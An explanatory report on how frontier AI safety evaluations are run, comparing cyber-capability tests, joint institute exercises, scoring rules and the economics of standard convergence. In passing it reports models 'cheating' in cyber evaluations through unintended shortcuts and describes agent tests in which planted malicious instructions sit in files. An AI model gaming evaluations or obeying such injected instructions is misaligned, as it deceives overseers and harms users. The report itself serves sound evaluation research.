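# Whether standards bodies for frontier AI safety evaluations converge on one protocol or fragment

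## What an evaluation protocol contains and who writes standards for it

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or tends to. An evaluator might ask a model to break into a computer network, or check whether it can troubleshoot the kind of laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. Most evaluations are of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Developers test their own models before release. Since 2023, governments have set up institutes that also test them, and a small industry of independent evaluators has developed.

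Many of these organisations have also begun to write rules for how to run such tests. These rules may converge on one procedure, or several procedures may persist whose results are not comparable. Which happens depends partly on what the rules cover. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government institutes, defines an evaluation protocol as the full set of operational procedures in an evaluation, covering which items to include, how to prompt and query the model, and how to score its responses. In its widest sense, the term also includes the risk being tested, the threshold that would count as dangerous, and how the result is reported.

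### One cyber-attack test, from choice of risk to published result

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. A week later the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of its ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Their short report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), is a good worked example because it shows most of the choices an evaluator faces.

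**Risk and threshold.** The institutes chose offensive cyber capability as the risk. They set no pass mark but compared Kimi K3 with other models, placing it well below the leading US models and somewhat above GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable model with openly downloadable weights. A developer also needs an absolute threshold to decide what protections a release requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, applies one from the company's own rulebook. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached that level.

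Nobody can test "cyber capability" directly, so evaluators pick tasks to stand in for it. UK AISI and CAISI used two. ExploitBench, a public set from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the model must turn each flaw into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the goal, so the two bodies limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks.

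Models may also have learned the answers to public tasks in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI itself suspects that the score is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been shown, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in. In response, OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Another remedy is a held-out test, whose items the evaluator keeps secret from developers.

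**Elicitation** is the effort an evaluator makes to draw out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. In long tasks, it depends largely on the budget of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. The institutes allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that the institute tested could finish The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. The same work estimated each model's time horizon on shorter cyber tasks, which is the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to about 14.

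A smaller token budget is sometimes the better choice. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, though it accepts that the cap understates what they can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often on the tasks that no time horizon can be calculated.

**Scoring and statistics.** Kimi K3 made ten attempts at The Last Ones, finishing one and reaching step 17 on average. An evaluator could report that the model can complete the attack, that it does so 10% of the time, or that it gets 53% of the way on average. If an evaluator counted a success whenever any of five attempts worked, a model with a 10% chance per attempt would score about 41%, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. Small samples also make the results uncertain. An exact 95% confidence interval for one success in ten independent runs is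 from under 1% to about 45%, and for six in ten, which one of the leading models managed, it is from about 26% to 88%. Because the two intervals overlap, the average step reached (17 against 28.5 for the top US models) is a useful second measure.

Another choice is whether to give partial credit. On ExploitBench, OpenAI counts how many of 16 intermediate capabilities a model demonstrates on each flaw. On ExploitGym, a similar benchmark in the same system card, only a complete exploit counts. Evaluators must also decide how to handle models that reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. This is now a routine problem, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

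**Access to the model.** The institutes tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which reduces refusals and shows maximum capability more clearly. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but its hosting arrangements limited the institutes to some of their usual tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability is therefore based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

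Versions of a model with the same name can perform differently. In AISI's first test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). A later version under the same name finished it in 6 of 10. Outside evaluators have to negotiate for access beyond the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers grant this access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

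**Reporting.** UK AISI and CAISI labelled their findings preliminary, showed confidence intervals and listed the ways the simulated network is easier than a real one. They were free to decide what to publish and when. Evaluators who depend on a developer's private information often have less freedom. Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

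### Agreeing on one layer and differing on another

An evaluation protocol has separate layers, which include risk and threshold, tasks, elicitation, scoring, access and reporting. Two organisations can match on one layer and differ on the rest. The Kimi K3 assessment and OpenAI's cyber testing of Astra came out six weeks apart, covered the same risk and shared a benchmark.

| Layer | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra |
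| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk and threshold | Cyber-attack; ranking against other models | Cyber-attack; the company's own "Critical" level |
| Tasks | ExploitBench; The Last Ones | ExploitBench; three other public benchmarks; internal tests; attacks on real software |
| Elicitation | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones | Up to 64 sub-agents in the attacks on real software |
| Scoring | ExploitBench success rate; average step reached on The Last Ones | ExploitBench capabilities pooled over five attempts |
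| Access | Restricted by the hosting setup | The developer's own |
| Reporting | Web page a week after release | System card on the day of release |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and Astra scored 100%. Most of that gap is probably real, since Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws. But readers cannot confidently compare the two percentages, because the joint assessment does not state how it combines repeated attempts. OpenAI pools five attempts and gives full marks for a flaw if any of them succeeds in running arbitrary code. OpenAI's own scores are not strictly comparable over time either, because the company adjusted its ExploitBench metric after its previous system card, which raised results slightly.

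Changes of this kind are often improvements. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of vulnerability discovery, graded some answers incorrectly, so it built a better grader and sent the fix to the benchmark's maintainer. If the maintainer adopts the fix, scoring will improve for everyone; otherwise, two versions of the benchmark will circulate under the same name.

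Differences in tasks can also affect the verdict. The security company Irregular tested Astra before release with its own set of challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) finds a meaningful risk to real-world systems but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke both. The two results are compatible, because the targets differed and "hardened" is a matter of degree. But the two tests would give different impressions of whether Astra meets a threshold defined in terms of hardened systems.

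*Convergence* is movement towards the same protocol, or towards protocols whose results people can compare or accept in place of each other. *Fragmentation* is the lasting use of protocols whose results people can neither compare nor accept in this way. Comparing two scores requires the same tasks and scoring, or a known way to convert one score into the other. A regulator can accept a result without either, as long as it trusts that the other party's procedure is good enough for the decision at hand. Mutual recognition, an agreement to accept results produced under another party's protocol, is therefore possible between bodies whose scores cannot be compared.

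Under these definitions, the number of protocols is a poor measure of fragmentation. AISI runs some cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and others at 100 million, which does no harm because the tests serve different purposes and AISI states the limit. A shared text also doesn't guarantee convergence. In August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, published a draft called the TEVV-Athlon Framework. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that the framework gives organisations a common four-stage method for building their own evaluations, instead of one-size-fits-all tests. If every organisation followed it faithfully, they would agree on how to design a test but could still produce results that can't be compared.

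Standards bodies can also diverge in vocabulary. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), reports that the main standards organisations' terms only partly overlap, and that translating between them is slow and error-prone. Some terms differ even between close partners. The NAAIMES guidance uses "capability elicitation" for what the NIST document it builds on calls "performance optimisation".

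### Standards, guidance, law and certificates

People use the word "standard" for rules of very different force. A *formal standard* is one that a recognised body has adopted through its own procedure. A *de facto standard* is a practice that has become common without a formal decision. ExploitBench may be becoming a de facto standard. A university published it, and within months two governments' institutes and a leading developer were reporting scores on it.

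*Published best practice* lies in between. An organisation with some authority recommends a way of working and leaves others free to ignore it. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft released for comment in January 2026, describes its adoption as voluntary and says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". A *legal requirement* differs from all of these because it is enforceable. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade makes the same distinction, treating compliance with a standard as voluntary and compliance with a technical regulation as mandatory.

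A rule can move from one category to another. In its pilot scheme for "zero drafts", NIST writes a text with public input and then submits it to a standards organisation as a proposal, expecting the text to change before it becomes a formal standard. One of the first two topics is AI testing, and NIST intends that draft to fit with the international standards on the subject. A voluntary standard can become binding once policymakers refer to it in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out.

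Writing a standard, testing against it and certifying the result are also separate jobs, often done by separate organisations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) only writes standards. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes testing as determining a product's characteristics, usually in a laboratory, and certification as an independent body's written assurance that the product meets specific requirements. In the Kimi K3 assessment, the institutes tested the model but did not certify it. Certification would have needed a requirement to certify against, but the assessment left the threshold open. It would also have needed a model that does not change. ITU warns that annual certificates quickly go out of date where models change weekly.

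### The bodies that write the rules

The formal standards organisations working on AI include ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, where national delegations have equal votes. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, writes standards to support the European Union's AI Act. ITU and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association whose standards work draws disproportionately on US participants, also work on AI standards.

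**Government institutes.** Eleven jurisdictions now have an AI safety institute or a similar body, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article published by the OECD's AI observatory. CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and publishes joint guidance.

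Several major AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes reports on managing severe risks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan another organisation, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Independent companies and non-profits such as Irregular, METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio test models. They have no formal authority to set standards, but others copy their methods. For instance, the NAAIMES guidance refers readers who want to test AI agents to an example protocol by METR.

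### What is at stake

For developers, the issue is largely cost. A company that sells one model in many countries would rather prepare for one test than for several, and according to the OECD article, standardised evaluations would make it cheaper to operate across borders and easier for new firms to enter. Evaluators benefit from knowing which methods others will accept, although one who has invested in private tasks may not want a shared set to replace them. Regulators need results they can act on, including results from abroad. ITU describes the aim as having a test run in Nairobi carry the same weight in New York, and observes that the protocols of laboratories doing deeper safety testing are currently "rarely interoperable". The public mostly sees only a headline number, and has little chance of telling whether two such numbers mean the same thing.

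Even so, a single protocol is not always desirable, because a mistake is harder to notice when every institute makes it. If every institute had agreed in 2025 to stop each attempt at a simulated network attack after 10 million tokens, their results would have matched, but all of them would have wrongly reported that no model could finish The Last Ones.

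## How far today's protocols agree

Evaluators agree most closely on how to plan and document a test. They agree much less on which tasks to use and how to score them, and least of all on what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

Written guidance is the easiest evidence to find, but it only shows which practices organisations accept on paper. Joint tests, in which several government institutes run the same benchmarks on the same model, show whether similar practices lead to similar results. In the first joint test, three institutes using nearly the same method got scores up to 6.5 percentage points apart, and they had to go through each other's code to find out why.

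### Principles on paper

In December 2025, NAAIMES members met researchers and AI companies in San Diego, and two months later they published eight areas of consensus. As UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out, members agree that evaluators should:

- state what an evaluation is for before developing or running it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
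- match elicitation to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- give uncertainty estimates and design tests with real-world use in mind
- consider how models behave in different languages and cultures.

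An evaluator could follow all eight points with almost any benchmark, token budget or pass mark. Two evaluators could both follow the point about elicitation even if one pushed a model to its limits and the other tested it as an ordinary customer would use it.

The members also listed questions they had not agreed on. One was whether evaluations should start from a risk model, an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. The others were what to prioritise on a limited budget, what information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems (a model plus its tools, filters and data) instead of models alone. Several of these questions are basic. For example, two institutes that disagree about whether a test needs a risk model may also disagree about what the test is supposed to show.

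Members completed more detailed guidance in July 2026, when they met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives better comparability between evaluations as one of its aims. The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers, and it assumes that the evaluator is using an existing benchmark. NAAIMES leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. It also leaves out several kinds of test:

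- tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to behave in a certain way
- assessments that need a human expert
- studies of "uplift", the extra help that a model gives people compared with what they could do without it.

These exclusions matter a great deal for frontier safety because The Last Ones, the simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 assessment, tests an agent, and the usual worry about AI and biological weapons is uplift. The most detailed international agreement so far covers the simpler tests, although NAAIMES notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and its members plan to work on agents next.

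Much of the written agreement also comes from one agency, NIST. It released its draft practices for benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The consensus list followed in February, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes it as "preliminary" and as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts, including that draft. The July guidance then built on the same draft. Similar advice in all three texts is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if three groups had reached it separately, although copying from a common source is also an ordinary way for practices to converge.

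The NIST draft covers how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results. NIST was tentative about the draft. When it requested comments, it asked which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging. It also expected to write further voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation.

NIST published one of these, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026 and is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. CAISI has accordingly renamed itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Uplift studies are hard to standardise because the tools available to the comparison group keep improving and participants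 differ in how well they use AI. Two careful studies a year apart may therefore measure different things.

### Elicitation

NAAIMES members have run three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The US took part only in the first, alongside the UK and Singapore. The three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model with openly available weights, and their technical experts met weekly to compare notes. They knew that two of the public benchmarks they had picked were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to learn about the process. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports these scores:

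| Institute | GSM8K (school mathematics) | SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3% | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7% | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The two benchmarks produced disagreement for different reasons. On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet their scores were the furthest apart. After sharing code and logs, the institutes traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's output and to how long a response they allowed. Once they fixed these problems, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

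On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US team spent extra time tailoring its instructions to the benchmark, and its score was over 9 points higher than the UK team's. Neither team had made a mistake, so debugging could not remove the gap. A well-tuned prompt gives a better estimate of what the model can do, while a plain prompt may give a score closer to what a casual user would get.

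The July 2026 guidance would probably have prevented the first problem but not the second. NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs and record settings, which makes errors like the one on GSM8K easier to find. It also says that scoring should always be the same across models, but that prompts and settings may vary with the purpose of the test. The US and UK teams could have followed this advice without changing their prompts, as long as they documented and justified them.

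The guidance is more exact about how to tune prompts without inflating the score. It recommends splitting a benchmark into three parts: two to five items for early exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported result. This is sensible because a prompt tuned on the final questions will look better than it is, but it leaves few items for the reported result when the benchmark is small. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws as its items, so 20–30% would be only about 8 to 12. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that it is usually the absolute number of items that matters.

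The guidance gives no values for most other settings. Evaluators choose the temperature (how random the model's output is), the reasoning effort and the number of attempts, and explain their choices.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic attempt to measure how much such settings matter. In the cyber-security part of the July 2025 exercise, which tested agents, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two anonymous open models on two benchmarks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then varied the settings. Most changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect, and neither did removing individual tools, because the models found simple workarounds. Higher temperatures lowered one model's performance and barely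 affected the other's. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes.

This somewhat surprised the participants, and it weighs against the 2024 results. It may also hold only for weak models. Neither model solved much of the harder benchmark, and one often spent its tokens repeating plans that had already failed. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that a low token limit could hold back more capable models. AISI's later results support this, since no model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators therefore can't keep the same token limit as models become more capable.

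All three exercises took place before the July 2026 guidance, so they can't show whether evaluators who follow it get results closer to each other's. A good test would be to give several institutes the same model, benchmark and written guidance, and let them compare scores only after all of them had finished.

### Tasks

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting in the July 2025 exercise. At a temperature of 1.0, one of the models succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode, a set of 79 cyber-security tasks, but in 10.5% on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks. Both benchmarks require the model to break into or decode something to find a hidden string of text. Institutes that agreed on every setting but used different benchmarks could therefore publish very different "cyber success rates" for the same model.

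The US did not take part in the exercise, but the other institutes used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written and published, so they shared some practical work even without a formal agreement.

Evaluators who share tasks also share any faults in them. One Intercode task gave a filename as "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this mistake. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Across the exercise, problems with the environment turned up in 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. The participants noticed these problems because they read transcripts, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have underestimated the models.

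Two countries sometimes need different answers to the same test item. The February 2025 exercise checked whether safeguards hold up outside English. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine NAAIMES members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, from French to Telugu. They started from 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Canada's institute assessed the Cantonese answers and found that some requests meant to be illicit were legal in Canada. For instance, one prompt involved infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. If every country had used the original marking, the scores would have been comparable, but some of the Canadian ones would have been wrong.

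Literal translation was also a problem, because English names in a translated prompt produced mixed-language inputs that made the test less effective. Vij and colleagues conclude that prompts should ideally be rewritten for each culture, but add that even then the test would be difficult to make equivalent across languages.

Some tests are also kept secret. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI. Its 600 chemistry questions concern techniques with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale keeps the data private, and its head of policy argues that governments need their own tests because models adapt to widely distributed ones. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outside evaluators cannot repeat the test.

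To reduce this problem, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a proposal hosted by Canada's innovation department (ISED), suggests that evaluators who withhold a dangerous dataset still explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps publish artificial examples. They could also share the real data with vetted recipients, such as other government institutes. The proposal leaves open how much of a test to hold back. Developers can use the public portion to generate similar training questions, so a small secret portion may not be enough. ISED expects that evaluators would have to withhold a large share to reduce this risk substantially.

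### Scoring

Many benchmarks have no answer key that a simple program can apply, so evaluators use another AI model as a judge. Both of the later joint exercises compared such judges with human raters. In the multilingual exercise, the judge disagreed with the raters on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then provided the harmful content.

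These errors are large compared with the differences evaluators are trying to detect. By human ratings, the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average, a gap of about 11 points. Judges did even worse when rating agents, which requires following a long series of actions. In the July 2025 exercise, UK AISI reports average disagreement with people of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. Human ratings are also imperfect, since annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. NAAIMES now advises evaluators to validate a judge against human ratings on a representative sample, but it doesn't say how much disagreement is acceptable.

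Evaluators also need to agree on what counts as a pass. In the fraud and data-leak part of the July 2025 exercise, in some tests, an agent had a harmless task but opened a file that contained a malicious instruction. The agent failed if it obeyed the instruction or refused the harmless task. An evaluator who cares only about harm would count the refusal as a pass and report a higher safety score from the same transcripts.

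### Why the number of attempts can decide the verdict

In an invented example, two regulators agree that a model is dangerous if it succeeds at a certain cyber-attack at least 50% of the time. They test the same model on the same task with the same tools, and it has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt.

The first regulator scores single attempts, so the model gets 10%, far below the threshold. The second gives the model ten independent attempts and counts a success if any works. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the model scores about 65% and exceeds the threshold. It first does so at seven attempts, when its score rises from about 47% to about 52%.

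Both regulators could defend their choice. Counting any success in ten attempts makes sense if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while a single attempt is the better measure if the first failure would alert the defenders. But a threshold of "a 50% success rate" means little unless it specifies the number of attempts.

It might seem that one score could simply be converted into the other. For a single task with independent attempts, it can. For a benchmark with many tasks, the average isn't enough. If the model succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its expected score when any of *k* attempts counts is the average over all tasks of

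1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose the average single-attempt score is again 10%. If every task has a 10% success rate, ten attempts raise the score to about 65%. If the model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts leave the score at 10%. Any other mix of success rates gives a score between these two, so converting a single-attempt score to a ten-attempt score requires results for each task, which evaluators often don't publish.

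The July 2025 exercise shows that retries can make a large difference to real models' scores. On Intercode, one model solved 39 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 45. These tasks all count as solved if one success in ten attempts is enough, but none count if the model must succeed every time. Scoring the same transcripts under these two rules therefore gives results 49 percentage points apart for the first model and 57 for the second.

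Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider measures that count a task as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeds. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on NIST's draft, argued instead that accuracy is not a sufficient objective and that NIST should treat reliability as a separate objective. The two proposals suit different purposes, since occasional success may be enough for an attacker but not for a business that depends on a model. NAAIMES accepts either kind of measure and asks evaluators to choose one that fits their purpose and document it.

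Statistical methods may be converging faster than scoring rules. In AI 800-3, NIST favours generalised linear mixed models, which can separate an AI model's ability from the difficulty of individual questions. NIST applied them to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that they often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Participants in the July 2025 exercise used AISI software that relies on a closely related method. Using similar methods can make the two institutes' error estimates easier to compare, even if neither adopts the other's software, but it doesn't determine which kind of success should count.

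### Risk and threshold

Because NAAIMES's guidance leaves out the interpretation of results, it contains no thresholds for danger. Developers mostly set their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' published policies by quoting them under shared headings. Its December 2025 version covers twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies agree a good deal about which risks to consider, most commonly biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and about the general plan of requiring stronger security and safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. A comparison of written policies can't show whether the companies would reach the same verdict on the same model.

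The wording of the thresholds gives some reason to doubt that they would. OpenAI's 2025 framework set the "High" level for biology and chemistry at meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables a novice to create a known threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and also to deploy them.

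The two definitions are close, and a very capable model would probably meet both, but the differences could matter for a model near the threshold. A comparison with the tools of 2021 counts all the help a model gives beyond an old search engine, while the same model may add little to what people can already find today, including through older AI models. Deploying a weapon is also harder than making one, so it matters whether a definition requires help with deployment. Neither definition sets how many test participants would have to succeed, so two companies with identical wording would still have to choose a test and a pass mark.

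Thresholds are even harder to set for complete AI systems, because what counts as an acceptable failure depends on where the system is used. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) notes that there is no universal standard and suggests two substitutes. Evaluators can list failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs overall, or they can compare the system with an earlier version, human performance or similar products. UK AISI and CAISI made this kind of comparison when they ranked Kimi K3 against other models. Comparisons describe progress well, but they are a poor test of danger when the whole field is improving, because a model can stay well below the leaders and still become able to cause serious harm.

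### Access and reporting

The main shared practice on access is to disclose what access the evaluator had. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record which provider ran the model and whether its safeguards were on. The provider matters because two companies can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example if one has compressed it to save money. The guidance sets no minimum level of access for a credible test. For complete systems, Singapore AISI recommends testing with the same access and filters that users have, whereas UK AISI and CAISI tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off. Both choices are reasonable, but the results aren't interchangeable, because the first approach measures the product and the second measures what the underlying model could do.

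Written agreement has gone furthest on reporting. ISED proposes that every report state the evaluation's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also wants confidence intervals in almost all reports. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so readers have no good reason to rank it below a model that scores 87. CAISI has published a report template, but NAAIMES members have not agreed on how strictly evaluators should follow such templates. ISED wants the templates to stay flexible, partly because rigid formats could encourage gaming.

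Agreed reporting rules don't guarantee complete reports. Under NAAIMES's guidance, evaluators should document how they combine repeated attempts, yet two of the network's own members left this out of the Kimi K3 assessment in the same month. In their defence, the assessment was preliminary, and ExploitBench is probably the kind of agent test the guidance does not formally cover, although readers most need the information for tests of this kind.

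## Why adopters settle on one protocol or keep several

Many disagreements between evaluators have no correct answer. The US and UK institutes that prompted Llama 3.1 differently in 2024 each had a reasonable method, and either could have adopted the other's. Whether such organisations settle on one protocol depends on what each gains by matching the others and loses by giving up its own method.

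Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly in technology markets such as telephones, computers and video players. Some of these markets settled on one standard within months of a decisive event, while others stayed divided until somebody negotiated a compromise.

### Network effects and expectations

A product has a *network effect* if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three ways this can happen. A telephone is directly more useful when more people have one. A popular computer is more useful indirectly, because programmers write more software for it. Owners of a popular car can more easily find a garage that knows how to repair it.

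All three have rough counterparts in evaluation. Readers learn more from a score on a popular test because they can compare it with the scores of many other models. Programmers have more reason to build tools for a popular protocol, and more evaluators learn to run it properly.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a product is worth *r* + *v*(*y*) to a buyer, where *r* is what the product would be worth with no other users, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects it to have, and *v*(*y*) is the value those users add. *v*(*y*) rises with *y*, but each extra user adds less than the one before. Buyers have to choose before they know how many others will join, so they act on their expectations.

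Suppose every developer values protocol A at 5 on its merits and protocol B at 6. Using the protocol that most others use adds 4, and using the less popular one adds 1. A developer that expects the others to use A gets 5 + 4 = 9 from A and 6 + 1 = 7 from B, so it chooses A. If it expects the others to use B, it gets 6 from A and 10 from B, so it chooses B. Either expectation comes true if all developers share it, so they can all end up using A even though they all think B is the better test.

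In Katz and Shapiro's model, when products are incompatible, the same costs and preferences can lead to one dominant firm or to several, depending on what buyers expect. If all products work together, the model has only one equilibrium (a stable outcome in which buyers' expectations prove correct), and the firms share the market equally.

In the model, firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible, even when society would benefit. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when society would lose. The firms as a group also gain less from compatibility than society does. If evaluation works the same way, the owner of a well-known benchmark has the least reason to help others translate its scores into those of other benchmarks, and developers will put less effort into comparability than the public would like.

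### A game with two developers

The conflict is easiest to see with two developers who each choose one protocol. Developer 1 prefers protocol A, perhaps because it has already built the software to run that protocol, and developer 2 prefers B. The table shows their payoffs, with developer 1's first.

| | Developer 2 uses A | Developer 2 uses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Developer 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
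| **Developer 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An outcome is stable if neither developer can do better by switching protocols while the other keeps its choice. If both use A, switching to B would lower developer 1's payoff from 3 to 0 and developer 2's from 2 to 1, so both stay. If both use B, switching to A would lower developer 1's payoff from 2 to 1 and developer 2's from 3 to 0, so both stay. If each uses its own favourite, either can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by switching to the other's. If each uses the other's favourite, either can raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by switching to its own.

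The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the developers disagree about which is better. If they can't talk to each other, they may instead end up in another equilibrium, where each chooses at random, picking its favourite three times out of four. They then match only 37.5% of the time and get an average payoff of 1.5 each, less than the 2 that a developer gets by agreeing to the other's favourite.

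If regulators began to accept either protocol, the payoff from a split, where each developer uses its favourite, could rise from (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5). Developer 2 would then abandon a shared A, because its payoff would rise from 2 to 2.5, and developer 1 would abandon a shared B for the same reason. A developer who left the split would drop from 2.5 to 2. The split would be the only stable outcome. Each developer would do best with its favourite whatever the other did, so better communication alone would not bring them together.

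*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives a general version of this game. Both outcomes in which developers share a protocol are stable as long as a developer would rather match on its less preferred protocol than use its favourite alone. With these numbers, that means the split payoff must be below 2.

A split can be stable even when both developers could do better. If the split gives each developer 2.5, their total is 5, the same as with a shared protocol. If it gave each developer 2.2, it would still be the only stable outcome, but the total would be 4.4. Both developers would then do better by sharing A, with developer 1 transferring half a point to developer 2, or by taking turns between A and B, since either arrangement would give each of them an average of 2.5.

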